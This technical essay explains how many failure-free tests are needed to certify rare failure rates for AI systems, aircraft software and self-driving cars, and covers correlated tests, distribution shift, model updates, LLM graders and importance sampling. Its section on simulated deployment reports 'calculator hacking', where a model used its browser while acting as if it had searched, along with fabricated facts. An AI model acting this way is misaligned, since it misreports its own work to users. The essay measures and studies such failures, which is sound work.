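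A better design accepts many false alarms to keep misses rare, and then rechecks the flagged cases. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) proposes this for scientific discovery, where the rare cases worth keeping are correct solutions. It first caps the rate at which the automatic check discards correct solutions, and then minimises the number of cases left for experts. MagicSchool's rule of unanimous agreement instead reduces false alarms but increases misses. If each run catches a failure 90% of the time, independently of the others, five runs all catch it only 59% of the time. That may be sensible for saving analysts' attention, but for a certificate it is safer to recheck a case if any run flags it.

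For CVaR, the grader must also record the size of each loss accurately. Mulumudi and colleagues use the fact that an average error of e in the recorded losses can change CVaR by up to e/α. To keep this bound below 0.1B at α = one in a million, where B is the maximum loss, the average grading error must be below one ten-millionth of B. If a grader wrongly records a loss of B in more than a fraction α of cases, the recorded CVaR equals B even for a flawless system.

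### Repeated and related tests

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers often run each prompt repeatedly. Suppose a system always fails on a fraction α of prompts and never fails on the rest. If the tester runs N distinct prompts k times each, the system passes every test with probability (1−α)^N, whatever k is. If α is one in a million, three million responses to 1,000 prompts would reveal a failure only 0.1% of the time. The clean-test count therefore applies to distinct prompts rather than responses.

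Repetition does help if failures are intermittent. Let the system fail with probability r on a fraction α/r of prompts, so that its overall failure rate is still α. The number of distinct prompts needed is then about

N ≈ ln(1/δ) × r / (α(1 − (1−r)^k)).

With r = 0.1 and ten responses to each prompt, 460,000 prompts are enough at α = one in a million. That is 4.6 million responses, compared with 3.0 million if every response had its own prompt. The tester doesn't know r, and a certificate that has to hold for every r needs three million distinct prompts.

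The same problem arises when tests share a conversation, a user or a template. Suppose the tests come in independent groups of k, and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same group. The variance of the observed failure rate is then larger than for independent tests by the factor

1 + (k−1)ρ,

which survey statisticians call the design effect. For groups of ten with ρ = 0.2, it is 2.8, so three million tests are worth about 1.07 million independent ones.

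This formula gives the variance, but when failures are rare, multiplying the clean-test count by it also gives enough tests for a certificate. In that case, ρ is almost equal to the probability that one test in a group fails, given that another has. The group containing a randomly chosen failure therefore has 1 + (k−1)ρ failures on average. Choosing a failure at random favors groups with many failures, so the average over all failing groups is no larger. The n tests thus contain at least nα/(1 + (k−1)ρ) failing groups on average. In the example, 8.4 million tests in 840,000 groups are enough.

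If no test fails, the results contain no information about ρ, since there are no failures to compare. The tester must then assume ρ = 1 unless they have other grounds for a smaller value. With ρ = 1, the design effect is k, so each group of k tests counts as one test.

Results can also form a single sequence, such as the log of a machine that runs continuously. Mulumudi and colleagues consider sequences in which the dependence between past and future shrinks exponentially with the gap between them, a condition known as β-mixing. For the choice among candidates under a moment ceiling M, they state that the excess CVaR is at least of order

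(1/α) M^(1/(1+λ)) (d log n / n)^(λ/(1+λ))

in the worst case, where d measures how varied the candidates are. This is the rate for independent data with n replaced by n/log n. The proof cuts the sequence into blocks of about log n results and treats each block as one independent draw. It does not, however, construct a sequence in which a whole block is worth no more than one draw.

For rare failures, such a sequence does exist, and it gives a similar bound for certifying a single system. In this sequence, failures come in unbroken runs and everything else is independent. The mixing condition limits an average over the whole sequence, so very rare runs hardly affect it. If the condition limits dependence to at most e^(−k) after a gap of k results, it still allows runs of about 13 failures at a failure rate of one in a million. There are then only a thirteenth as many runs as failures, so a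 clean test needs about 39 million results instead of three million. The permitted run length grows in proportion to log(1/α), so a condition that looks strict for ordinary results can be weak for rare failures.

### When use differs from testing

Let η be the total variation distance between test and deployment outcomes, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. The failure rate in deployment can then exceed the rate in testing by η. To certify a deployment rate of α, the tester has to certify a test rate of α − η, so

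n ≈ ln(1/δ) / (α − η).

If η is half of α, the required number of tests doubles. If η is at least α, no number of tests is enough, because deployment may include a type of situation that has probability α, never occurs in testing and always causes a failure.

For losses between 0 and B, the shift can raise CVaR by as much as Bη/α. At α = one in a million, a shift of one in ten million can therefore add 0.1B. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, prove a sharper version. For η below α,

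CVaR_α(deployment) ≤ (η/α)B + (1 − η/α) CVaR_(α−η)(testing).

In the worst case, new situations with loss B fill a fraction η/α of the tail, and the worst test outcomes fill the rest. If the test CVaR at tail level α − η is 0.05B and η is a tenth of α, the bound is 0.145B. When η is at least α, the theorem gives only the trivial bound B. The theorem requires that the probability of a loss above any given threshold be at most η higher in deployment than in testing, which is a slightly weaker condition than a total variation bound of η.

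*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies such bounds to planning under uncertainty, where a simplified model replaces one that takes a lot of computation to simulate. A tester who runs millions of tests in a simulator can certify the worst one in a million only if the simulator's losses match the real ones to well within one part in a million.

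Checking that η is this small is as hard as certifying the system. The tester needs three million observations of deployment, as many as for a clean test, to have a 95% chance of seeing a type of situation that occurs once in a million cases. A tester with three million real situations could test the system on those instead.

Total variation is too pessimistic, however, if deployment only changes the mix of familiar situations. Suppose no situation is more than w times as common in deployment as in testing. The failure rate can then grow by at most a factor of w, so a test with no failures needs w times as many samples to certify the same limit. With w = 2, η can be as large as 0.5, which would rule out any useful certificate under the previous argument, but six million tests without a failure are enough to certify a limit of one in a million. The bound must hold for rare situations as well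 as common ones, and no finite w covers a situation that occurs in deployment but never in testing.

### New versions

Developers often change an AI system's underlying model, standing instructions or tools. Littlewood's rule for repaired software also applies to these changes, so only tests of the new version count unless some assumption links it to earlier versions.

Tests of successive versions can be combined to bound the versions' average failure rate. If version i fails at rate p_i and is given n_i independent tests, the probability that all versions pass all their tests is at most e^(−Σ n_i p_i). Three million clean tests in total therefore certify, at 95% confidence, that the average failure rate, weighted by the number of tests of each version, is at most one in a million. But if only 100,000 of those tests were on the latest version, its rate could be 30 in a million. The joint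 limit applies to the latest version if no change made the system worse, because its rate is then no higher than the average. This is a strong assumption, since changes to software sometimes do make it worse.

A developer can try to link the new version's failure rate to the old version's by running both on the same inputs. If their outputs differ in at most a fraction η of cases, the failure rate can rise by at most η. Showing that η is below α takes another 3/α runs or more, so the comparison saves no runs. It can save grading, since the developer only has to examine the outputs that changed. If the new version answers 1% of three million inputs differently, the developer has 30,000 outputs to grade. If a model words its answers differently each time, nearly all outputs may change, which would eliminate the saving.

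The grader's error rates can change too. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's judges, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and the company traced the drop to the judge. Even an unchanged judge can be more accurate on one model's outputs than on another's. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the same judge was 45% accurate on one model's responses to direct harmful requests and 58% accurate on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against using one calibration for several models without evidence that the error rates match. After a new release, the tester may need to measure the miss rate again before counting any clean tests.

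## Test volumes at one in a million compared with the data available

Even with independent tests and perfect grading, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure to certify a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence. Depending on the system, handling three million cases could take anywhere from a few minutes to centuries. Aviation engineers faced this problem early because their failure-rate limits are far stricter than one in a million.

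### Software for aircraft

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, consider a control system with a limit on failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it first fails. Butler and Finelli calculate how long testers would wait for that failure with different numbers of units running at once.

| Units on test | Average wait for one failure |
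|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Certification at 95% confidence takes three times as long and requires that no unit fail. With 10,000 units, that is 342 years, and Butler and Finelli note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten. Even a failure limit of one in a million per hour, which they class as moderate reliability, would require testing ten units for 34 years.

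The limits are strict for good reason. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the civil aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flying hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, which implies about 100 million flying hours. If the whole fleet flew for 30 years without such a failure, that record would be enough to certify a rate of only 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 30 times the limit, so operating data alone could not confirm the requirement within the fleet's lifetime.

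They also ask how much longer a program will run if it has already run for t₀ hours without a failure. Suppose the tester starts by treating all failure rates λ as equally likely. After t₀ clean hours, the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over this density gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. For an even chance of 10⁹ more hours without failure, the tester must first observe 10⁹ such hours. A tester who can run the program for only a thousand hours, and wants an even chance of a million, essentially has to believe before testing that it can run for a million.

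A good record with earlier products only weakly supports such a belief. If ten systems built by the same method all met their requirements, and the tester began with no opinion of the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one will too. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it will miss its requirement, which is high for a system that must almost never fail.

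### Debugging and faster testing

Most test campaigns find bugs, and developers repair them. A reliability growth model uses the record of successive repairs to predict the failure rate after the latest one, without requiring a new failure-free test. Butler and Finelli apply this approach to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities, which implies that each repair divides the failure probability by about four.

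If the trend continues, the program reaches the required rate, 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, after 23 repairs. But the developer must first find the 23rd bug, which on the same trend would take about 10¹⁴ inputs, or 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even if the trend holds over eleven orders of magnitude, that is only 2 to 25 times shorter than the 1.14 million years in the table.

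Real programs tend to improve more slowly as debugging goes on. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of testing. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds, so nearly twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. The bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, and each later repair reduces the failure rate by a smaller amount. Adams found that in some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

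Testing faster than real time is more promising if the system receives few inputs. The expected wait for a failure is the number of inputs per mission, times the time needed to test one input, divided by the allowed failure probability. With 0.1 seconds per test and the same limit of 10⁻⁹ per ten hours, Butler and Finelli obtain these times:

| Inputs in operation | Expected test time to one failure |
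|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They expect little practical benefit for the real-time systems they study. A flight controller needs its ten inputs a second, slower systems usually take longer to compute each answer, and the tester also has to check the answers. Even with the two approaches combined, finding the last bug under the growth model still takes 19 to 66 years for a system that has one input a minute and is tested a thousand times faster than it operates.

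Computing has become much cheaper since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini say that testers can now simulate very long campaigns. The two worry more about whether the test equipment and the grader are trustworthy. They also reject the fixed limits, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, that other writers had attributed to them, because what testing can establish depends on the system and the budget. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per demand, which would take three billion demands without a failure to certify.

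### Road miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied the clean-test formula to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its own rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and about 96 people would die during the test.

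At the time, Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009. According to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023), the company's cars passed one million miles with nobody behind the wheel in January 2023. A million miles without a death would certify a rate of at most 300 deaths per 100 million miles, 275 times the human rate. Larger fleets accumulate the required miles proportionally faster, but miles driven by earlier software count only with an assumption about how the versions are related.

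Developers usually want to show that their cars are safer than human drivers, which takes longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate of five billion miles to show a 20% improvement, and criticises RAND and two car-industry studies for using a normal approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The approximation matters little at five billion miles, because a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would still have about 44 deaths, against 55 at the human rate. But such a fleet would pass the test only about half the time, because 44 deaths is at the threshold for statistical significance. Reducing both error probabilities to 5% would take about 22 billion miles.

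Injury rates are much easier to test. In the same year there were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, which is close to one in a million per mile. A fleet could show that its rate is no higher by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take the hundred cars about nine weeks. Kalra and Paddock likewise conclude that a few million miles could demonstrate acceptable injury and crash rates if the cars performed perfectly. Google's fleet did not meet that condition, since two of its 11 crashes involved injuries.

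### Conversations with a language model

Language model developers can produce test cases much faster by replaying real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. LLM graders check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same graders check real traffic.

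The work covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release. Among categories of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

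Williams and colleagues also registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 before looking at its real traffic. The first was that the simulation would predict rates better than assuming no change from the previous model. The results did not support it, partly because many rates had hardly changed. The second was that the simulation would do better than estimates from the difficult prompts. It did so in six of nine categories, but the researchers had corrected the analysis after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmatory.

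The largest relative error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, a factor of 21. Chance cannot explain this, because 200,000 replies at the actual rate would have contained about 70 cases. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as the software that generated the replies. They estimate that with a perfect environment the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

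Such errors matter more for a certificate than for a forecast. The largest absolute gap was for fabricated facts, which were forecast at 127 cases per 100,000 but occurred at a rate of 322. The total variation distance between simulated and real outcomes was therefore at least about 0.002, or 2,000 times the tail level of one in a million. If the tester knows only that the distance is about this large, no number of replayed conversations can certify a rate of one in a million. If the tester could instead assume that no failure is more than 21 times as common in reality as in simulation, 63 million clean replies would be enough. But the factor of 21 was the worst case among 20 categories in one release, which is weak evidence for a universal limit.

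The results also do not show how accurate the forecasts are for very rare failures. The least common of the 20 categories in GPT-5.4's traffic occurred 22 times in a million replies, and the most common more than 3,000 times.

### The search for unknown misbehaviour

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour, meaning one that nobody had listed in advance, occurs in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of 0.00286% or more, about 29 in a million. To derive this threshold, Williams and colleagues assumed that there are at most ten new kinds, and that their audit finds any kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. They divided an error probability of 5% equally among the ten kinds, leaving 0.5% each. A kind with an expected count of 20 appears fewer than ten times with probability 0.5%, and 20 in a sample of 700,000 is 0.00286%.

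Under the same rules, a threshold of one in a million would require 20 million conversations instead of 700,000. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers call this consistent with the hypothesis. That conclusion depends on the audit's sensitivity, for which their one positive example is calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Their automated audit, run in retrospect on a simulated deployment, would have found it before release.

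A tester can do better by looking for a single kind of failure with a grader that never misses it. If that failure never appears in the sample, the clean-test formula gives the limits in the table below. The table includes two smaller experiments by Williams and colleagues. In one, they replayed 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection that outside auditors can also use. In the other, they used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent, Codex.

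| Sample | Size | Limit at 95% confidence if no failure appears |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, for each model | 100,000 | 30 in a million |
| Codex tasks | 120,000 | 25 in a million |
| ChatGPT, each of the three earlier releases | 200,000 | 15 in a million |
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 | 700,000 | 4.3 in a million |
| ChatGPT, all four releases | 1.3 million | 2.3 in a million |

The last figure limits only the average over the four models, weighted by sample size. None of these samples can certify a CVaR below the loss bound B at α = one in a million. With 700,000 clean conversations, a tester could certify a CVaR of 0.1B only for the worst one in 23,000 conversations.

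The limits also apply only to the kind of traffic in the sample. The ChatGPT data excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Each simulation covered only one reply, so it could miss failures that develop over several turns with the new model. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is less than 10%.

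Tasks for coding agents are harder to replay, because a new model may run commands that the old one never ran. The researchers had another language model simulate the agent's tool responses, and gave it the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past responses. When a GPT-5.4 judge was asked to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these aids, the figure was 11.6%. This is good evidence that typical simulated tasks look real, but such a comparison would not detect a difference in one task in a million.

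### Minutes for a chat service, years for an agent

A chat service that answers a billion requests a day handles three million in under five minutes. It takes under an hour to handle 30 million, which is enough to certify a CVaR of 0.1B if all are clean. It takes under five hours to handle the 190 million needed to estimate a CVaR of B/2 to within 0.1B. Grading the answers takes more effort than collecting them.

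However, the service has this traffic only after release, and at this scale a limit of one in a million is rather weak because it allows 1,000 failures a day. An operator who wants no more than one failure a day must certify a rate of one in a billion, which takes three billion requests without a failure.

Before release, the developer has to pay for every test. The table gives the cost of a clean test campaign at several illustrative prices per test, which should include both computation and grading.

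| Cost per test | 3 million tests, to certify a failure rate of one in a million | 30 million tests, to certify a CVaR of 0.1B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $30,000 | $300,000 |
| $1 | $3 million | $30 million |
| $100 | $300 million | $3 billion |
| $10,000 | $30 billion | $300 billion |

At a cent per test, the campaign is cheap for a large company. A long agent task could cost $100 if an expert has to check the work, which would bring the cost of certification to hundreds of millions of dollars for each version. An agent only moderately better than the limit also needs several times more tests to have a good chance of passing.

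Time can limit testing more than money does. A developer running 1,000 agents in parallel on eight-hour tasks completes 3,000 tasks a day, so three million tasks take 1,000 days. The developer will probably have replaced the model by then. A hundred self-driving cars making ten-mile trips around the clock would need 500 days to complete three million trips. If 10,000 patients a year receive an implanted medical device and each patient is one trial, three million trials take 300 years.

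Agents and chat services can be tested in many copies at once, and failing a simulated task does no more harm than completing it. Cars and medical devices have neither advantage when tested on real roads or in real patients.

### When a single failure is unacceptable

Heavier use shortens the test, but it also makes failures more frequent. Suppose a service handles V requests a day and its operator wants at most one failure every T days on average. The allowed failure rate is then 1/(VT), so the test needs 3VT requests without a failure, which take 3T days of normal operation whatever V is. Certifying at most one failure a century would therefore take three centuries without a failure. The operator can shorten this only by testing outside normal operation.

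Testing before release seldom supplies the missing data for a heavily used service. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a chat service that has passed three million tests without a failure has only a 0.3% chance of handling its first billion requests without one. The operator can correct an offensive reply and carry on, but if the failure is help with a mass-casualty attack, even a correction on the first day of use may come too late.

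Real use also cannot reveal an unacceptable failure in advance, because a test that allows no failures exposes a bad system only when the system fails. If the system is bad, a trial in real use with a 95% chance of exposing it has a 95% chance of causing the failure it is meant to rule out. The failure may be harmless in a laboratory, but in real use the harm has already happened by the time the operator learns of it.

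A gradual release helps when the operator can tolerate a few failures but not thousands. Suppose graders need a day to find a failure and the true rate is one in a million. The chat service would have about 1,000 failures that day at full traffic, but about one if the new model received 0.1% of requests. At this level of traffic, the operator would still need three days to complete a test of three million requests with no failures.

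Records of a product's earlier use are hard to count as test data for a new application. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a critical application and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. These logs would appear to certify a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But the system keeps information in memory while it runs, so they argue that everything it receives between start-up and shut-down forms a single input. If each run lasted 1,000 hours, the logs would contain only 100,000 trials. The calculation also requires the new application to produce the same distribution of inputs, and they doubt that anyone could show this in practice.

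Even a long record may leave a condition untested if it was the same in every test. In another of their cases, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals at all. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Every earlier hour of use with the signal available would have counted as a clean test.

Littlewood and Strigini discuss two ways to proceed when testing cannot establish the required rate. A regulator can approve a system on other grounds, as happened under the aviation guidelines of the time. These relied on good development practice and set no numerical limit for software errors, because the available methods of estimating them were not trusted enough. Engineers can also design the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors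 were never to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, a level that about 30,000 failure-free tests can certify at 95% confidence, so other safeguards have to provide the remaining protection.

Combining several modest safeguards produces a very strong one only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on each output. Each version fails once in a million executions, and the program runs once a second. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the probability that the system fails in an hour could be as high as about 1%.

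Testing for independence requires as much data as testing the whole system. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, which is hundreds of times more often than independence predicts. A 100-year test would have a 92% chance of producing no joint failure. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs. Joint failures were much more common than independence predicts, but the researchers could observe this only because the versions failed fairly often, about seven times in 10,000 inputs.

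For a complex system with a simple backup, Littlewood proposes a less demanding assumption, that imperfection in the backup is independent of failures in the main system. The backup may be simple enough for engineers to prove it correct, and they can assign a probability to the proof being wrong. He pessimistically assumes that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. If the main system fails on at most one demand in 10,000 and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the combined failure probability is at most one in a million. This reduces the required tests from three million to 30,000, but the factor of 100 comes from a judgement about the proof.

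## Importance sampling and adaptive search for failures

The test counts so far assume that situations appear in testing as often as in deployment, so nearly all tests go to cases where failure is unlikely. A tester who controls a simulator, or how a language model samples its answers, can use importance sampling, the standard method for making failures more common in testing and correcting for this afterwards. If the tester knows roughly where the failures are, importance sampling can replace hundreds of millions of tests with a few thousand.

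### Weighting the draws

Let p(x) be the probability of outcome x in deployment, and let μ be the failure rate, the total probability of all failing outcomes under p. (In this section p and q are distributions, not failure rates.) The method has four steps.

1. Choose another distribution q under which failures are more common.
2. Draw n outcomes from q.
3. Give each failing outcome the weight p(x)/q(x), and every other outcome the weight zero.
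4. Average the n weights.

The result is correct on average, because an outcome that q produces ten times too often counts for a tenth as much. Summed over the failing outcomes, q(x) × p(x)/q(x) is just p(x), which adds up to μ. The only requirement is that q must be able to produce every failure that can occur in deployment. The variance of the estimate is

( Σ p(x)²/q(x) − μ² ) / n,

where the sum again runs over failing outcomes. The best possible q is p restricted to the failures and rescaled. Every weight then equals μ and the variance is zero, but to build this q the tester would already have to know μ.

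For example, suppose a machine fails when a standard normal disturbance exceeds 4.753, which happens once in a million cases. Let q be the same distribution with its mean moved to 4.753. Half of all draws from q are failures, and their average weight is two in a million. Counting non-failures as zero, the average over all draws is one in a million, which is the failure rate μ. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) analyses this choice of q. Its formula for the average squared weight gives a variance of about 5.4μ² per draw, compared with about a million μ² for plain sampling. Estimating μ to within 10% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 2,100 draws instead of 384 million.

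For a general q, *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, under fairly general conditions, about e^D draws are necessary and sufficient, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target distribution to q. For a failure rate, the target is p restricted to the failures. Under plain sampling, D is ln(1/μ), so the estimate is 1/μ, or a million draws. For the shifted normal distribution, D is about 1.6, so the estimate is about 5 draws. These estimates are only orders of magnitude, and a tester who wants 10% accuracy needs a few hundred times as many draws in both cases.

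A bad q can be much worse than plain sampling. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can turn an intractable problem into an easy one but can also give infinite variance. In the example, the variance is infinite if the standard deviation of q is below 0.7, because q then produces extreme disturbances so rarely that their weights grow without limit.

### Choosing q without knowing where the failures are

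The tester in the example knew that only large positive disturbances cause failures. To see what happens without such knowledge, we can divide the possible outcomes into a million groups, each with a deployment probability of one in a million, provided no single outcome is too likely. The probabilities of these groups under q add up to 1, so at least one group has a probability of at most one in a million under q.

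Now suppose the system fails only in that group. The probability that n draws from q all miss the group is at least (1−α)^n, so the clean-test bound still applies: about three million draws at 95% confidence when α is one in a million. For CVaR, the same argument with smaller groups, each of probability αε/B, gives 30 million draws at ε = 0.1B.

This group is not unusual, because if we choose the failing group at random, its average probability under q is exactly one in a million, whatever q is. A distribution that makes some groups a thousand times more common has to make others rarer. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives a related result for any fixed pair p and q. It uses the divergence between them to derive a minimum number of draws, and constructs functions for which fewer draws give a large error with high probability.

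A cautious tester can draw half the outcomes from p and half from q. Every outcome is then at least half as likely as in deployment, so six million draws without a failure are enough even if q was chosen badly. That is at most twice as many draws as sampling from p alone would need.

We can also calculate how much a tester must know to make a given saving. Suppose every possible failure is at least k times as common under q as in deployment. A clean test then needs only

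n ≈ ln(1/δ) / (kα),

so k = 1,000 reduces three million tests to about 3,000. But the outcomes that q makes at least k times as common can have a total deployment probability of at most 1/k, since otherwise their probabilities under q would add up to more than 1. To save a factor of 1,000, the tester must therefore know a set that contains every failure but at most one deployment case in a thousand.

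If a self-driving car could fail only on icy roads, and one trip in a thousand were icy, 3,000 icy trips without a failure would certify a failure rate of at most one in a million trips. If the car can also fail in fog, the icy trips don't measure that risk.

### Adaptive search

A tester can use each result to choose the next test instead of fixing q in advance. Most automated searches for failures work this way, and the previous argument seems not to apply to them because they can learn where to look.

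Suppose there are N equally likely inputs, far more than anyone can test. A fraction slightly above α, chosen at random, fail, and the rest give zero loss. Until the search finds a failure, every query returns zero loss, so the results cannot guide it. Its queries up to that point could therefore have been listed in advance (a randomized search has one list for each sequence of random numbers). Each new input on the list fails with probability of about α, so n different inputs all pass with probability of about (1−α)^n. If α is one in a million, the search needs about three million queries to have a 95% chance of finding a failure. The probability of missing every failure is an average over all placements of the failures, so for any given search, at least one placement is at least this hard.

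Some knowledge of how failures cluster makes the task a little easier. A tester who knows that the failures fill exactly one of a million known groups needs to test each group at most once, so 950,000 tests find the failing group with probability 95%.

Similar limits hold for averages. In *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994) prove lower bounds for algorithms that estimate the average of a function over a huge domain. These bounds match known algorithms up to a constant factor. For values between 0 and 1, Goldreich's *A Sample of Samplers* gives an algorithm that needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² evaluations, which is close to the lower bound. Plain random sampling achieves the same rate.

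Search is much more useful for showing that a system is unsafe than for showing that it is safe. If it finds a region where the system always fails, and the tester knows the probability of that region in deployment, the failure rate is at least that probability, and a few dozen tests may be enough to show it. But if the search finds nothing, the tester can conclude that the system is safe only if there is reason to think the search would have found its failures.

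### Estimates that look precise but are too low

The most dangerous errors occur when q covers some types of failure and misses others. Suppose the machine in the example also fails when the disturbance is below −3.8, and the tester does not know this. The true failure rate is then about 73 in a million. A draw from the shifted q falls below −3.8 with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, so 2,100 draws will almost certainly include none. The estimate stays close to one in a million, with a 95% margin of error of about 10%.

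The method is still correct on average, even though nearly every campaign gives an answer 73 times too low. About one campaign in 80 trillion includes a draw below −3.8, whose weight of more than five trillion makes the answer far too high. Arief and colleagues prove that the underestimation happens generally in the two-sided problem as failures become rarer. The estimate settles near the probability of the region that q covers, and the observed spread of the weights stays small, so a tester who uses that spread to judge accuracy gets no warning.

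Adaptive methods can fail in the same way. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, tested several on a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions and failure probabilities as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. One was the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits q to the most extreme outcomes found so far. When q could have only one peak, the method found only one of the regions and underestimated the failure rate by about 50%, although its estimated relative error was usually below 5%. It worked well when q could have two peaks, but someone testing a real system would not know how many to allow. Adaptive splitting, which restarts the simulation from the outcomes that came closest to failure, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

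### Guaranteed bounds when worse conditions never help

A tester can avoid this error by finding an upper bound on the failure rate instead of estimating it directly. Both papers by Arief and colleagues do this under an assumption they call orthogonal monotonicity. They describe each situation by several non-negative numbers, such as the strengths of different disturbances. The assumption is that if the system fails in one situation, it also fails in every situation where all the numbers are at least as large. So if the system passes a test, it is also safe in any situation where none of the numbers is larger.

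With a single disturbance, this assumption lets one test bound the failure rate. Suppose the tester knows that only large positive disturbances can cause a failure, but not how large they must be. If the machine survives one test at 4.753, its failure rate is at most one in a million, with certainty.

With two independent disturbances, one passed test with both at 4.89 gives the same limit, because a failure then requires at least one of them to exceed 4.89. But a system that fails this test might still be far safer than required, since both disturbances exceed 4.89 together only once in four trillion cases. The tester would then need several passed tests near the edge of the failure region, and usually many more when there are more disturbances.

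The first stage uses any search algorithm to collect passed and failed tests. The passed tests mark out a region that must be safe, and everything outside it is treated as a failure. This enlarged failure region contains the true one, so its probability is an upper bound on the failure rate. The second stage estimates that probability by importance sampling. The tester knows the exact shape of the enlarged region, so they can give q a peak at the most likely point of every part.

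Arief and colleagues prove that the final estimate falls below the true failure rate μ by more than a chosen percentage with probability at most δ. The number of draws grows as a power of log(1/μ) rather than as 1/μ. However, the guarantee does not limit how far the estimate can exceed the true rate. If the first stage produces few passed tests near the edge of the failure region, the estimate is still valid as an upper bound but too high to be useful.

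The edge of the enlarged region also tends to be jagged, which requires many peaks. Using a neural network to define the region can make the edge smoother while still including every point not known to be safe. In a simulation of one car following another, where the leading car randomly changed its acceleration 15 times in 60 seconds, this reduced the number of peaks from 5,644 to 42. Plain simulation produced no crashes. Arief and colleagues calculate that about 1,000 runs, or 400 seconds of computing, would be enough to assess whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸, while plain simulation would take 3.7 months.

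They describe this driving problem only as close to monotone, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it. Monotonicity rules out isolated pockets of failure like those in the worst-case arguments above. A driving system with a software bug triggered by one particular speed would violate it. Language model prompts have no obvious order from mild to severe, so it is unclear how to state the assumption for them.

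### Rare outputs of language models

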